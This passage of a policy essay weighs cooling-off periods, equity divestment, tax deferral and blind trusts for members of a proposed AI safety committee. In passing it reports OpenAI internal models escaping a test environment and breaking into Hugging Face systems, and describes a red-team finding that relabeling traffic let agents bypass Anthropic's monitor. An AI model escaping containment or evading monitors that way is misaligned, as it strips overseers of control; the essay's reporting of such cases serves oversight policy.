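| Employee | Cannot serve | Cannot lead on any of the company's medicines | Sits out all the company's medicines |
| Adviser on general matters | Cannot serve | Cannot lead on any of the company's medicines | Sits out all the company's medicines |
| Adviser on one medicine, or investigator in its clinical trial | Cannot serve | Cannot lead on that medicine or others for the same condition | Sits out that medicine |
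| Shareholder | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |

An employee who worked on a particular medicine also cannot be rapporteur for competing medicines that treat the same condition. Copying that rule literally would be a mistake in AI, because frontier models are general-purpose products and nearly all compete with one another. Under it, a former lab employee could not lead a review of any lab's model for three years.

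The agency has changed some of these rules. An earlier version permanently barred former executives, including chief executives, from work on their old company's drugs, according to BioPharma Dive. The current policy has no such lifetime bar. The rules also used to be looser for ad hoc experts, who join for a single question, than for committee members, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Experts to submit updated declarations of interests by end January 2015*. Under the revision that took effect in May 2025, both groups face the same rules, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Handling competing interests*.

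The agency can still hear from a specialist who fails the test by inviting that person as an expert witness, who gives written or oral testimony but takes no part in the discussion or the conclusions. Witnesses give oral testimony only while the company is in the room, and the company may question them. An AI committee could use this arrangement to learn how a lab's current monitoring works from someone who left the lab last month.

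### How quickly the expertise ages

Three years is a modest part of the time it takes to develop a drug, but a very long time in frontier AI. Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, a six-month wait would span about 15 Google releases, and waits of 12, 24 and 36 months would span about 30, 60 and 90. The pace may not hold, and the count exaggerates how much there is to relearn because several of the four models belong to the same generation. A more useful measure is what people who have already left labs would have missed by early December 2026.

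- *Six months.* Someone who left in June was gone before OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They know how the lab monitored its models before the incident, but not what it changed afterwards. Most of the training methods would still be familiar.
- *Twelve months.* Someone who left in December 2025 also missed the first assessment in which an outside evaluator worked inside a lab and tested its internal systems, in March 2026. The last model they worked on has probably been replaced.
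- *Twenty-four months.* Someone who left in December 2024 was gone before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Much of the risk from internal use now depends on what such agents may do and who is watching them. This person would have to learn about it from others.
- *Thirty-six months.* Someone who left in December 2023 was gone before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, an early reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They may never have seen a lab train a model this way.

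*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives another indication of how fast labs change. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside labs continuously, with access like an employee's, because systems change in the gaps between regular reviews. It also suggests asking whether a lab's current alignment techniques will still work in three, six and twelve months. If people with full access to a lab are asked to look only a year ahead, somebody who left two years ago can't know much about its present methods.

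Not all insider knowledge goes out of date at that rate, though. In the March assessment, a staff member from the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, and changing one setting relabeled the traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Knowing which setting to change becomes useless once the lab fixes the flaw, but knowing to check whether a monitor depends on a label that can be changed will be useful for years.

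A former employee may also know how a lab makes decisions, including who can really delay a release, what happens when a bad test result arrives a week before launch, and which problems staff discuss without writing them down. They may know where to look for weak evidence, such as a claim of robustness based on easy attacks or on tests of only part of a system. This knowledge goes out of date as companies reorganize, but much more slowly than knowledge of internal tools.

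Experts can also work during the waiting period. Two years at an independent evaluator or a government institute would keep an expert's knowledge far more current than two years in an unrelated job. A statute could explicitly count this work toward the waiting period, as long as the former lab isn't paying the expert.

### The argument over exclusion

Charnock and colleagues oppose excluding everyone with prior connections to a lab, which they write would likely be "both impractical and undesirable" because so few people have the relevant expertise. They would rely mainly on disclosing conflicts and managing them proportionately, along with measures such as rotating evaluators between reviews. They accept that each measure has drawbacks. For example, rotation means new evaluators have to learn a lab's systems from scratch.

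This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but it doesn't settle how long a temporary wait should be. It also concerns evaluators, who publish findings that other people can check. A committee member's vote may block a product worth billions, so it is reasonable to set stricter rules for members than for evaluators, just as the European Medicines Agency sets stricter rules for a chair than for an ordinary member.

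The best defense of longer periods is that access to a lab can replace recent employment there. METR's evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks on site. If a committee can send its members or staff into a lab on similar terms, someone who has been away for two years might need only a few weeks to catch up on the details, and would already have the knowledge that goes out of date more slowly. The committee would then lose little by waiting for old loyalties to fade.

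But access is often much worse than that. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The visit was planned for two days but took six. A committee with such limited access, or with the seven-day deadlines in the FRONTIER Act, would badly need a member who already knew the systems. A legislature that wants experts to wait a long time between leaving a lab and joining the committee should therefore first give the committee permanent access to the labs.

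### Suggested lengths

Most former staff should be eligible for appointment as soon as they leave a lab, and one year of staying out of that lab's matters seems about right. After a year, the lab has probably replaced the models they worked on, but they still recognize most of what it does. Stricter rules should apply to people who had more power at the lab or will have more power on the committee. A chair sets the agenda and can't easily step aside from a fifth of it, so chairs should not be appointed until their period away from the lab is over. Even the longest period below is shorter than the five years that US law requires an accountant to have been out of practice before chairing the audit regulator.

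The periods in the table are judgments based on the American and European rules, since there is no good measurement of how fast loyalty to a lab fades. Each period starts when the person leaves the lab, unless the table gives another starting point, and is meant for someone who has already sold any equity. A standard that would constrain only the former lab belongs in the first column of periods, not under "General standards".

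| Past role | Former lab's models and safety cases | Rival labs' models | General standards | Appointment as chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher or engineer | 12 months | No wait | No wait | 24 months |
| Executive, or anyone who approved releases | 24 months | No wait | 12 months | 36 months |
| Adviser on a single model or test | 12 months, for that model or test only | No wait | No wait | 12 months |
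| Recipient of a special payment on leaving for the committee | 24 months from the payment | No wait | No wait | 24 months from the payment |
| Registered lobbyist for the lab | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 36 months |

As long as any lab relies on a test or safeguard, including a rival lab that has adopted it, a member who designed it should not judge whether it is adequate. This restriction should have no fixed end because a good evaluation can stay in use through several generations of models.

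Empty seats are the clearest sign that a waiting period is too long, particularly if good candidates say they would have accepted but took a job at another lab during the wait. Other signs are frequent waivers, members asking about methods that the labs have abandoned, and members relying on a lab's own staff to explain its test results. Complaints from industry may be right, but they are weaker evidence because they come from companies whose products the experts review. For example, EFPIA, the European drug companies' federation, warned that strict readings of the European Medicines Agency's policy could worsen "significant workforce challenges", as reported in Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*.

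If the waiting period is too short, members will keep finding their own work, or that of people they managed, in the files they review. Labs may time an employee's departure so that the wait ends just before the committee reviews an important model. Once the wait is over, the committee should compare how a lab's former employees and other members vote on that lab. With five labs and a few dozen votes a year, only a large difference would be noticeable. Former employees could be more lenient than other members or, if they left angry, harsher.

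## Making members sell lab equity

The waiting periods suggested above assume that the expert has already sold any lab equity. Selling can take more than a year, and some holders have signed contracts that forbid it. If a statute only requires members to divest within 90 days, someone with old, freely tradable shares can easily comply, but many of the people a committee wants cannot.

The federal criminal statute on financial conflicts bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own holdings, but it doesn't require them to sell. An agency can order a sale when an official would have to sit out so much work that they couldn't do the job. On a committee overseeing a handful of competing labs, almost anyone with lab shares is in that position. The main alternative to selling is a trust.

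### The steps

Consider a member appointed on January 4, 2027, who holds 100,000 Anthropic shares bought years ago for almost nothing.

1. *Identify the holding.* The member lists everything in the household whose value depends on a lab's value. The lab should check the list against its own share register, because people forget old option grants.
2. *Set a deadline.* Nominees to Senate-confirmed federal posts usually promise to sell within 90 days of confirmation. For shares that the holder can't yet sell, the 90 days should start on the first day a sale is possible.
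3. *Find a buyer.* A broker can sell listed shares in seconds. A holder of unlisted shares has to look for a buyer or wait for the lab to organize a sale.
4. *Obtain consent.* An unlisted lab normally has to approve the transfer. After a listing, the member may need an early release from a lock-up, a contractual ban on selling for a set time.
5. *Deal with the tax.* Some federal officials can defer capital gains tax with a certificate of divestiture, but they must have it before they sell.
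6. *Reinvest.* The money has to go somewhere that doesn't recreate the conflict.
7. *Certify.* The member signs a statement that the household owns no lab equity and has no right to buy any back, and attaches the broker's records. Without the promise about buying back, a friendly buyer could keep the shares safe until the member's term ended.

Ethics officials usually recommend reinvesting the proceeds in broad index funds, but Google is a frontier lab and makes up a large part of most American index funds. If the member put $8.3 million into a fund with 5% of its assets in Google, they would indirectly own $415,000 of Google stock. Federal rules generally allow this in a diversified fund, and a committee probably should too, since the alternative is to restrict members to government bonds. However, the statute should rule out funds that specialize in technology or AI.

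### Shares in an unlisted lab

Before it listed, Anthropic cautioned against any unapproved sale or transfer of its stock, according to Forge Global. Many companies also have a right of first refusal. If a holder finds an outside buyer, the company can buy the shares itself on the same terms. Some buyers won't spend weeks negotiating a purchase that the company can take over at the end.

Most staff therefore sell in company-run tender offers. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning one at a valuation of at least $350 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation*, 2026). Former employees could also take part, and the total might reach $5 billion to $6 billion (Gülen, *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, 2026). The sale fell short of the $6 billion investors wanted because employees kept shares ahead of the listing,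 according to Bloomberg.

At the $83 offer price, Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, roughly three times the valuation in the tender. New shares account for part of that increase, but someone who had to sell in the tender to join a committee would still have received well under half of what the shares were worth in November. A forced sale can also benefit the seller if the price later falls. Whether a member gains or loses by selling therefore depends on the date of the appointment, and candidates will know that when they consider the job.

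OpenAI is still unlisted, so a committee member made to sell its shares would have to find a private buyer. The company has filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that weak investor interest led OpenAI to cut the most it hopes to raise from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. This makes it a poor time for a member to have to sell privately by a deadline.

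In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation, in a tender offer limited to people who had held their shares for at least two years. A committee member can't count on another such offer within 90 days. If OpenAI went public on June 30, 2027, with a common 180-day lock-up for its staff, a member appointed that January who had no earlier chance to sell would have to wait until December 27, nearly a third of the way through a three-year term.

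The lab's control over sales matters most in the weeks before a member reviews its models. The lab could delay the sale if it expects the member to be critical, or offer a generous price if it likes the member, without having to explain why.

A statute can remove most of the lab's discretion over a member's sale. It could give the lab 30 days to either approve a sale to any lawful buyer or buy the shares itself. The price could be that of the lab's latest tender offer if it held one within the past six months, and otherwise be set by a valuer the committee chooses. The lab's own tax valuation is a poor substitute because companies have reason to keep it low so they can grant options cheaply. Anything the lab pays above the set price should count as a payment to a future regulator. A lab that doesn't want a stranger to own its shares can buy them itself.

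### Shares in a listed lab

Listing a lab's shares gives holders a market to sell in, but not immediately. The banks that run a listing ask insiders to accept a lock-up, a period when they can't sell, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. According to Anthropic, a few existing holders sold 23.6 million of its shares in the offering itself. Nearly all other holders had to follow a timetable for selling.

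The company's November 10 amendment let current and former staff, along with directors and officers other than the founders, sell some shares on the first day of trading. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the amendment capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked securities and set later releases at 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date. The final prospectus kept that structure. The dates and amounts below come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and the last column is the running total divided by the 15.5 billion shares under lock-up and similar agreements.

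| Release date | Most shares that come free | Running total as a share of all locked shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 (first trading day) | 315 million, for staff and other nonfounders | 2% |
| December 15, 2026 (day 27) | 303 million | 4% |
| January 5, 2027 (day 48) | 303 million | 6% |
| January 19, 2027 (day 62) | 353 million | 8% |
| February 2, 2027 (day 76) | 353 million | 10% |
| Second full trading day after results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | 21% |

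More shares come free over the next year until none are locked. The figures are ceilings for large groups of holders, so you can't tell from them how many shares any one person can sell on a given date. But if the member's 100,000 shares came free at the same pace as the total, about 79,000 would still be locked just after the annual results. An April 4 deadline, 90 days after the January appointment, could easily pass before the member could sell most of them.

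The market could absorb the shares much faster. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day. A holding worth $100 million at the next day's closing price of $88.30 would be about 1.1 million shares, or 0.13% of that volume. The company and its banks can usually release a holder early, and doing so for a handful of committee members would do them almost no harm. A statute could require labs to write this exception into future lock-ups. Without early release, a member has to stay out of work that affects the labs until they can sell the shares.

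Securities rules can add to the wait. Staff often hold shares that the company never registered for public sale. The simplest way to resell these generally becomes available once the company has filed public reports for 90 days, according to the model prospectus text in the law firm Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale*. For Anthropic, that would be mid-February 2027.

Insider trading law is a bigger obstacle, and joining the committee makes it worse. Listed companies usually let most employees trade only during a window of a few weeks after each earnings report. Former employees may be free of those windows, but they still can't trade on important information that the public doesn't have. Someone who left a lab recently may well know about an unreleased model, and after joining the committee may soon know that it is about to block one. If the member then sells shares because the law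 requires it, the sale could look exactly like criminal insider trading.

A preset trading plan can deal with this. The holder sets the dates, amounts and prices while they have no inside information, and a broker makes the sales regardless of what the holder learns later. Under rules in force since 2023, most people must wait 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, while directors and officers must wait at least 90. The member should therefore adopt a plan before opening any of the committee's confidential files. A plan does not override a lock-up, so the first sale must come after both the lock-up and the waiting period have ended.

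Such plans are still unusual for ordinary staff. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), citing *The Information*, reported in July that Anthropic was considering requiring all employees to use them after the listing, but had not decided. It also cites a law firm's finding that only 13% of S&P 100 companies required or encouraged even directors and executives to trade exclusively through plans. A lawyer quoted in the article pointed out that employees lose the freedom to trade when they like. This is an advantage for a committee member, because nobody can accuse them of timing their trades.

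### Tax, with and without a certificate

The top federal rate on long-term capital gains is 20%, plus a 3.8% tax on investment income, for a total of 23.8%. The member with 100,000 old shares sells them at $83 each for $8.3 million. The shares cost almost nothing, so nearly all of that is gain, and the federal tax is about $1.98 million, leaving $6.32 million before state tax. California taxes capital gains as ordinary income, so a member who still lives there could owe the state about $1 million more.

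Without the forced sale, the member could have chosen when to pay this tax, or kept the shares until death and let heirs avoid it. Section 1043 of the US tax code (26 U.S.C. 1043) addresses this unfairness for some officials by letting them defer the tax. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules in the executive branch, can issue a certificate of divestiture if an official reasonably needs to sell an asset to comply with those rules. The official then has 60 days after the sale to put the proceeds into US government debt or an approved diversified fund, and owes no tax on the gain until selling the replacement. In the best-known case, Henry Paulson sold about half a billion dollars of Goldman Sachs stock in 2006 when he became Treasury Secretary.

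With a certificate, the member can reinvest the full $8.3 million and owes no tax now. The new investment takes on the old shares' cost for tax purposes, so the $1.98 million tax is only deferred. If the member earns 5% a year for a three-year term and then sells everything, they end up with about $7.32 million after tax with the certificate and about $7.08 million without it. The certificate is therefore worth around $240,000, far less than the tax bill it postpones. It is worth more to people who keep the new investment for decades.

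It also helps some kinds of equity much more than others. This table shows three people who each sell 100,000 shares at $83. It uses the top federal income tax rate of 37% and leaves out payroll and state taxes.

| What the member has | Tax due on sale without a certificate | Effect of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Old shares that cost almost nothing | About $1.98 million | Defers all of it |
| Shares just delivered under RSUs, when the price was $83 | None, because the holder owes income tax on delivery | None |
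| Options with an exercise price of $2.91, exercised and sold the same day | About $2.96 million | None |

Tax law treats the value of newly delivered RSU shares, and the profit from exercising options this way, as pay. A certificate of divestiture defers tax only on the gain from selling property, so it most benefits early employees who bought their shares cheaply. A recent hire with the same holding may have no gain to defer.

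Only officers and employees of the federal executive branch, federal judges, and in some cases their family members are eligible. Special government employees, whom an agency appoints to work no more than 130 days in a year, are not, which could exclude most outside experts on a part-time federal committee. Members of state committees are also ineligible, as are the private assessors that the FRONTIER Act would license and the company directors in the White House accord.

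Congress can also create a public regulator whose members are not federal employees, as it did in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that regulates auditors. A safety committee on that model might have more freedom over pay, but its members couldn't get certificates of divestiture unless Congress amended the tax code.

If part-time committee members worked 150 days a year instead of 120, they could become eligible to defer the tax on selling their lab equity, but they would also face the stricter rules for regular federal employees, including a ban on outside pay for their government work. Congress could avoid this tradeoff by explicitly adding committee members to section 1043, which allows the deferral. A state legislature could defer only state tax.

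Only someone already in office qualifies for the deferral, so a candidate who sells before appointment gives it up.

### Awards that nobody can sell

An employee can't sell unvested RSUs because the shares aren't theirs yet. Suppose the member also had 50,000 unvested RSUs, worth $4.15 million at the offer price. The lab can let the member lose them, deliver the shares early, or replace them with cash.

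| Approach | What the member receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture | Nothing | Many candidates will turn down the job |
| Accelerated vesting | 50,000 shares, before income tax, which the member then sells | The lab is rewarding someone for becoming its regulator |
| Cash before service starts | Up to $4.15 million, before tax | As with accelerated vesting |
| Cash in installments during service | Up to $4.15 million, before tax | A crime for most federal employees if it pays them for government work |

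Installments are the worst option because the lab could stop paying, so the member would have a financial reason not to upset the lab, just as if they still held the RSUs. A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, bars executive branch employees from taking pay for their government work from anyone except the government, and bars others from paying it. The statute has an exception for genuine pension, stock bonus and similar benefit plans that a former employer maintains, but a lab that created a new plan for one departing researcher would have trouble using that exception.

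The ban does not cover payments made before the person starts the government job. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), Boeing had given lump sums to five executives who were leaving for federal posts, to make up for the income they expected to lose. The Supreme Court held that the statute applied only to people who were government employees when they received the money. A lab can therefore pay in full on the researcher's last day, although the payment may trigger the two-year recusal described earlier.

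Section 209's ban on salary supplements doesn't cover special government employees, officials who serve without pay, or members of state or private bodies. A lab could therefore legally supplement the salary of a part-time expert on a federal committee throughout their term, unless another rule prohibited it. The committee's own statute needs to include the ban and apply it to all members, regardless of employment status.

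Several large Wall Street banks wrote contracts that let employees keep unvested stock if they left for government, though they would have lost it by leaving for most other jobs. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticized the practice in 2013. The next year Senator Elizabeth Warren opposed the nomination of Antonio Weiss, an investment banker, to a senior Treasury post, partly because Weiss stood to receive about $20 million in unvested pay on leaving Lazard. Weiss withdrew from consideration in January 2015 and became an adviser to the Treasury Secretary, which required no Senate vote. Later that year Senator Tammy Baldwin and Representative Elijah Cummings introduced a bill to ban such payments, but it did not pass.

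The banks argued that employees had already done much of the work behind these awards, and that few could afford to enter government if they lost them all. This argument has some merit. Selling an accelerated award immediately also leaves a member with less of a conflict than keeping an unvested one. But the contracts singled out government, which weakens the banks' case. If the stock is a reward for past work, an employee who leaves to teach should keep it too. A bank that pays only future officials seems to be buying something other than past work, even if it is just goodwill.

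A reasonable rule would let committee members keep whatever the lab gives everyone who leaves after the same length of service, and prohibit anything extra. At most labs that means forfeiting unvested equity, which will put off some good candidates. Public money can make up some of that loss without making the member feel obligated to the lab.

### Burns and Hogarth

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Burns reportedly gave up Anthropic equity to take the post. Within days, the department picked Chris Fall instead, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

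Accounts differ on whether Burns had started. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An earlier version of that story said Burns would leave the center, which suggests that Mitchell first understood the situation differently. Duncan reported in the *Washington Post* that the White House pushed Burns out after four days on the job. Both accounts could be true, since new officials often spend their first week on paperwork.

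The department gave no detailed reason. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. If the department objected to Burns's history at Anthropic, giving up the equity did not remove that objection.

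It isn't clear how much equity Burns gave up, or how much of it had vested. But Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in its February funding round and was worth about $1.1 trillion by November, so even allowing for new shares, the same equity would probably have been worth more than twice as much at the listing. If Burns sold any vested shares before the appointment formally took effect, the sale wouldn't have qualified for a certificate of divestiture.

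Ian Hogarth's appointment in Britain went much better. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, wrote in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that companies should slow their race to "God-like AI". The article disclosed investments in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and a role in a venture capital firm, Plural. In June the government named Hogarth chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend on the safety of advanced models. The investments had to be dealt with before Hogarth could do the job.

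Hogarth's holdings were harder to sell than one block of employee stock. An early investor selling a stake in an unlisted lab needs a buyer and usually the lab's consent. A partner's share of a venture fund covers many companies at once, and the part tied to a lab may be almost impossible to sell separately. Investors may also own shares in start-ups that build nothing like a frontier model but are customers or suppliers of a lab, a problem few employees have. A rule that made members sell everything remotely connected to AI would have excluded nearly anyone with Hogarth's background. A better rule focuses on labs and on companies whose value depends heavily on a lab.

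The taskforce could not block a model and relied on labs to give it access voluntarily, so its chair had less power over the value of any holding than a member of a safety committee would have. Hogarth did at least get a lasting job in return for dealing with the investments. He stayed on as chair when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and again after a change of government the following year.

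### Appointing before selling

A government can cancel an appointment quickly, and a member who has already sold their lab equity can't undo the sale. After the Burns case, a sensible candidate will ask for a secure position before selling anything. The statute should therefore make the appointment final before requiring the sale, set a fixed term, and allow removal only for serious misconduct, incapacity or breach of the ethics rules.

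That promise may be hard to keep on a federal committee. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal by the president, so a member might be dismissed despite the wording of the statute. The law could protect members more dependably by guaranteeing their salary for the rest of the term if they are dismissed for any reason other than misconduct. The salary wouldn't replace the gains an Anthropic engineer gave up by selling equity, but it would make it expensive for the government to dismiss the engineer after four days.

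If people can take office while they still own lab shares, some will delay selling, especially if the price is rising. Members should therefore have very little to do until they sell. After appointment, a member would adopt a trading plan or apply for the lab's consent to sell, and obtain a certificate if eligible. Until the shares are sold, the member could learn the committee's procedures and help to hire its staff, but not open a lab's confidential files or vote on anything that affects labs. If the member still owns shares at the deadline and could have sold them, the seat becomes vacant.

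This sequence leaves a seat partly idle for weeks if the member holds listed shares, and possibly for most of a year if the shares are unlisted. The committee can shorten that period by choosing members several months before their terms begin and making those appointments binding. A federal member would normally have to take office before selling to defer the tax, so Congress would need to extend eligibility for the tax-deferral certificate to people with a binding appointment.

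## What a blind trust can and cannot fix

Under US law, a member who puts lab shares in a blind trust still has a conflict until the trustee sells them. If a lock-up stops the member from selling for months, it also binds the trustee, so the trust wouldn't let the member start work at once without a conflict. The member would, however, give up control of the shares without having to find a buyer or pay tax yet.

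### How the American trusts work

The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 created two kinds of trust for federal officials. The rules for both are now in 5 U.S.C. 13104(f) and the regulations at 5 CFR part 2634.

An official can put almost anything they may legally own into a *qualified blind trust*, including a single company's stock. The trustee, who can't be the official's relative or business partner, decides when to sell the assets and what to buy instead. The statute lets a lawyer or accountant serve as trustee, but the Office of Government Ethics accepts only banks and investment advisers except in unusual cases. The office must approve the trustee and certify the trust document before anyone signs it, so a committee member who wants a trust in place on their first day has to start well before then.

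After that, the official and the trustee may communicate about the trust only in writing, and the office checks each of the official's messages first. The official can ask for cash or state a general aim such as long-term growth, but can't ask what the trust holds. Each quarter the trustee reports the trust's total value without naming any holding.

The assets that the official originally put in are an exception. The trustee must promptly tell the official when one of them has been completely sold or is worth less than $1,000. Until that notice arrives, the asset still counts as the official's own under the conflict-of-interest laws. Anything the trustee buys later doesn't count, because the official doesn't know about it. At $83 a share, a member who put in 100,000 shares would still have a conflict after the trustee had sold 99,000, because the remaining 1,000 would be worth $83,000.

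A *qualified diversified trust* frees the official from the conflict laws from the first day, but it can accept only a broad mix of easily sold securities. No company may make up more than 5% of the portfolio, and no economic or geographic sector more than 20%. The trust cannot accept securities of companies with substantial activities in the official's main area of responsibility, so a member of a safety committee could not put lab shares in it.

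The Office of Government Ethics certifies trusts only for the executive branch, so a state committee would need its own certifying office. The committee's statute should also include the rule on original assets, or members could claim that moving their shares into a trust had ended the conflict.

### Why a trust full of lab shares is not blind

A member who puts 100,000 Anthropic shares into a trust knows that the trust holds them. The trust becomes blind only as the trustee sells the original assets and buys others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Use of Blind Trusts By Federal Officials*. The regulations in the eCFR also treat the original assets as something that could still influence the official.

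The quarterly reports can even help the member work out whether the trustee has sold any shares. Suppose the trust starts with $8.3 million of lab shares and the price then falls 10%. If the next report gives a total of $7.47 million, the trustee has probably sold nothing. If the trustee had sold half the shares before the fall and kept the cash, the total would be about $7.89 million.

Under the U.S. Code, a blind trust can't accept an asset with any restriction on its sale or transfer, such as a lock-up, unless the ethics office expressly approves the restriction. An unlisted lab's right to veto sales would need the same approval. Even with approval, the trustee can't sell until the lock-up ends or the lab consents. Unvested RSUs usually can't go into a trust, since award agreements normally forbid employees to transfer them.

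A qualified blind trust may not contain anything its owner is legally prohibited from holding. If the committee's statute bans members from owning lab equity, they can't put that equity in a blind trust, even temporarily while they wait to sell it. The statute would need an explicit exception to allow this.

The member's power to order a sale is also limited. An official can instruct the trustee to sell all of an original asset if it creates a conflict with duties the official took on after setting up the trust. Someone who sets up the trust before joining the committee can clearly use this power. If the shares go in on the day of appointment, it is less clear that the duties came later, so the statute should let members order the sale of lab shares at any time.

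One advantage of a trust over keeping the shares is that a sale looks much less like insider trading, because the trustee who decides to sell hasn't seen the committee's confidential files. A preset trading plan offers similar protection with less paperwork.

The penalties are weak for holdings of this size. A court can fine an official or trustee up to $10,000, about the price of 120 Anthropic shares, for deliberately breaking the rules on sharing information.

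### A timeline for $8.3 million of shares

Suppose the member from the earlier example puts all 100,000 shares into a qualified blind trust on January 4, 2027, the day of appointment, and the ethics office has approved any restrictions on them. The table assumes the price stays at $83 and the trustee sells as soon as possible. In the lock-up column, the member's shares are released at the same pace as Anthropic's locked shares overall. The unlisted lab allows no private sales before it lists on June 30 with a 180-day lock-up.

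| Date | Listed lab, no lock-up | Listed lab, Anthropic's lock-up | Unlisted lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Conflicted, $8.3 million unsold | Conflicted, $8.3 million unsold | Conflicted, $8.3 million unsold |
| January 8 | Conflict ends once the trustee reports the sale | Conflicted, $7.8 million unsold | Conflicted, $8.3 million unsold |
| Just after the lab's annual results | No conflict | Conflicted, $6.6 million unsold | Conflicted, $8.3 million unsold |
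| June 30 | No conflict | Conflicted until the last locked shares are sold | Conflicted, lock-up begins |
| December 27 | No conflict | Conflicted unless the last shares are free and sold | Trustee can sell; conflict ends with the report |

In every column, the conflict ends no earlier than it would if the member sold the shares directly. It could end much later, because the federal rules give the trustee no deadline. A cautious trustee would probably want to diversify quickly, but one who expected the lab's shares to rise could keep them for the member's whole term, and the member would have to stay out of the lab's matters throughout.

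### Mark Carney's Brookfield awards

Canadian law treats a blind trust much more generously. Ministers and other senior officials have 120 days to sell certain assets, including shares, or place them in a blind trust. Prime Minister Mark Carney chose a trust.

Carney chaired Brookfield Asset Management, a large investment company, until January 2025. At the end of 2024 he held 409,300 options on its stock, worth about US$6.8 million, according to Parliament Audit's *The Prime Minister Still Holds $6.8 Million in Brookfield Stock Options* (2026). Later testimony to Parliament revealed that he was also entitled to a future payment from a Brookfield fund, according to Dhaliwal's *Brookfield’s profits soar nearly 500% under Carney gov* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Juno News. Many lab employees hold similar awards. The owner knows what they are, and a trustee often can't sell them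 to anyone else.

Prime Minister Carney also has a conflict-of-interest screen, under which his chief of staff and the country's top civil servant keep matters involving certain companies away from him. By November 2025 it had applied in six cases, two of them public, according to the Government of Canada's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2025). The campaign group Democracy Watch says the screen is far too narrow. It covers 103 companies, while Brookfield invests in more than 2,000, according to Peltz's *Carney knowingly profiting off investments, experts say* (2026). Democracy Watch also argues in *More Key Information to Close Unethical Loopholes* (2026) that testimony from Brookfield's representative confirmed that the trust isn't blind.

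A parliamentary committee with a Conservative chair largely sided with the critics in April 2026. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2026) recommended that prime ministers sell all such assets within 60 days of taking office, since a blind trust "does not constitute true divestment." It also recommended that nonpartisan civil servants run the screens and keep a log of the matters they held back. Carney's Liberal Party attached a dissent. The ethics commissioner, Konrad von Finckenstein, had told the committee that the law was working quite well. He proposed several amendments, including a ban on apparent conflicts, but did not propose ending blind trusts.

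Some witnesses defended the existing approach. Andrew Stark, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that trusts and recusals let successful people enter politics without suffering financially. Michael Wernick, a former head of the civil service, warned that making people give up all their financial gains could keep those with private-sector experience out of public life. This is also the best argument for letting AI experts use trusts. But officials screen out only a handful of the thousands of matters a prime minister works on, whereas a similar screen could remove most of a safety committee member's work.

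The committee's recommendations are not binding, and its previous review of the law, completed in 2014, led to no reforms. In November 2026 Carney asked the commissioner for another screen, this time because a close friend runs the satellite company Telesat, which does extensive work for the government (Walsh (2026), in *PM Carney asks ethics watchdog to impose conflict-of-interest screen*). The parliamentary committee's chair, John Brassard, wants Carney to divest fully before awarding future contracts (Legree (2026), in *Q&A*), but selling every Brookfield holding would not remove a conflict that comes from a friendship.

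Britain relies on a ministerial code instead of a statute, as its parliamentary standards commissioner, Daniel Greenberg, explained to the Canadian committee. Ministers declare their interests and take advice on whether to sell them, put them in a blind trust or stay out of certain decisions. A trust can leave the public knowing less about a minister's interests. Rishi Sunak had one as chancellor, and in November 2020 he declined to say whether it included an investment in Theleme Partners, a hedge fund where he had once been a partner. Theleme had a large stake in Moderna, whose Covid vaccine the government was buying.

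### Selling on a schedule or swapping for a fund

A committee could require the trustee to sell the member's shares on fixed dates. This would prevent the trustee from holding the shares for years and the member from influencing the timing. But it would require a change to the standard federal trust document, which leaves decisions about sales to the trustee.

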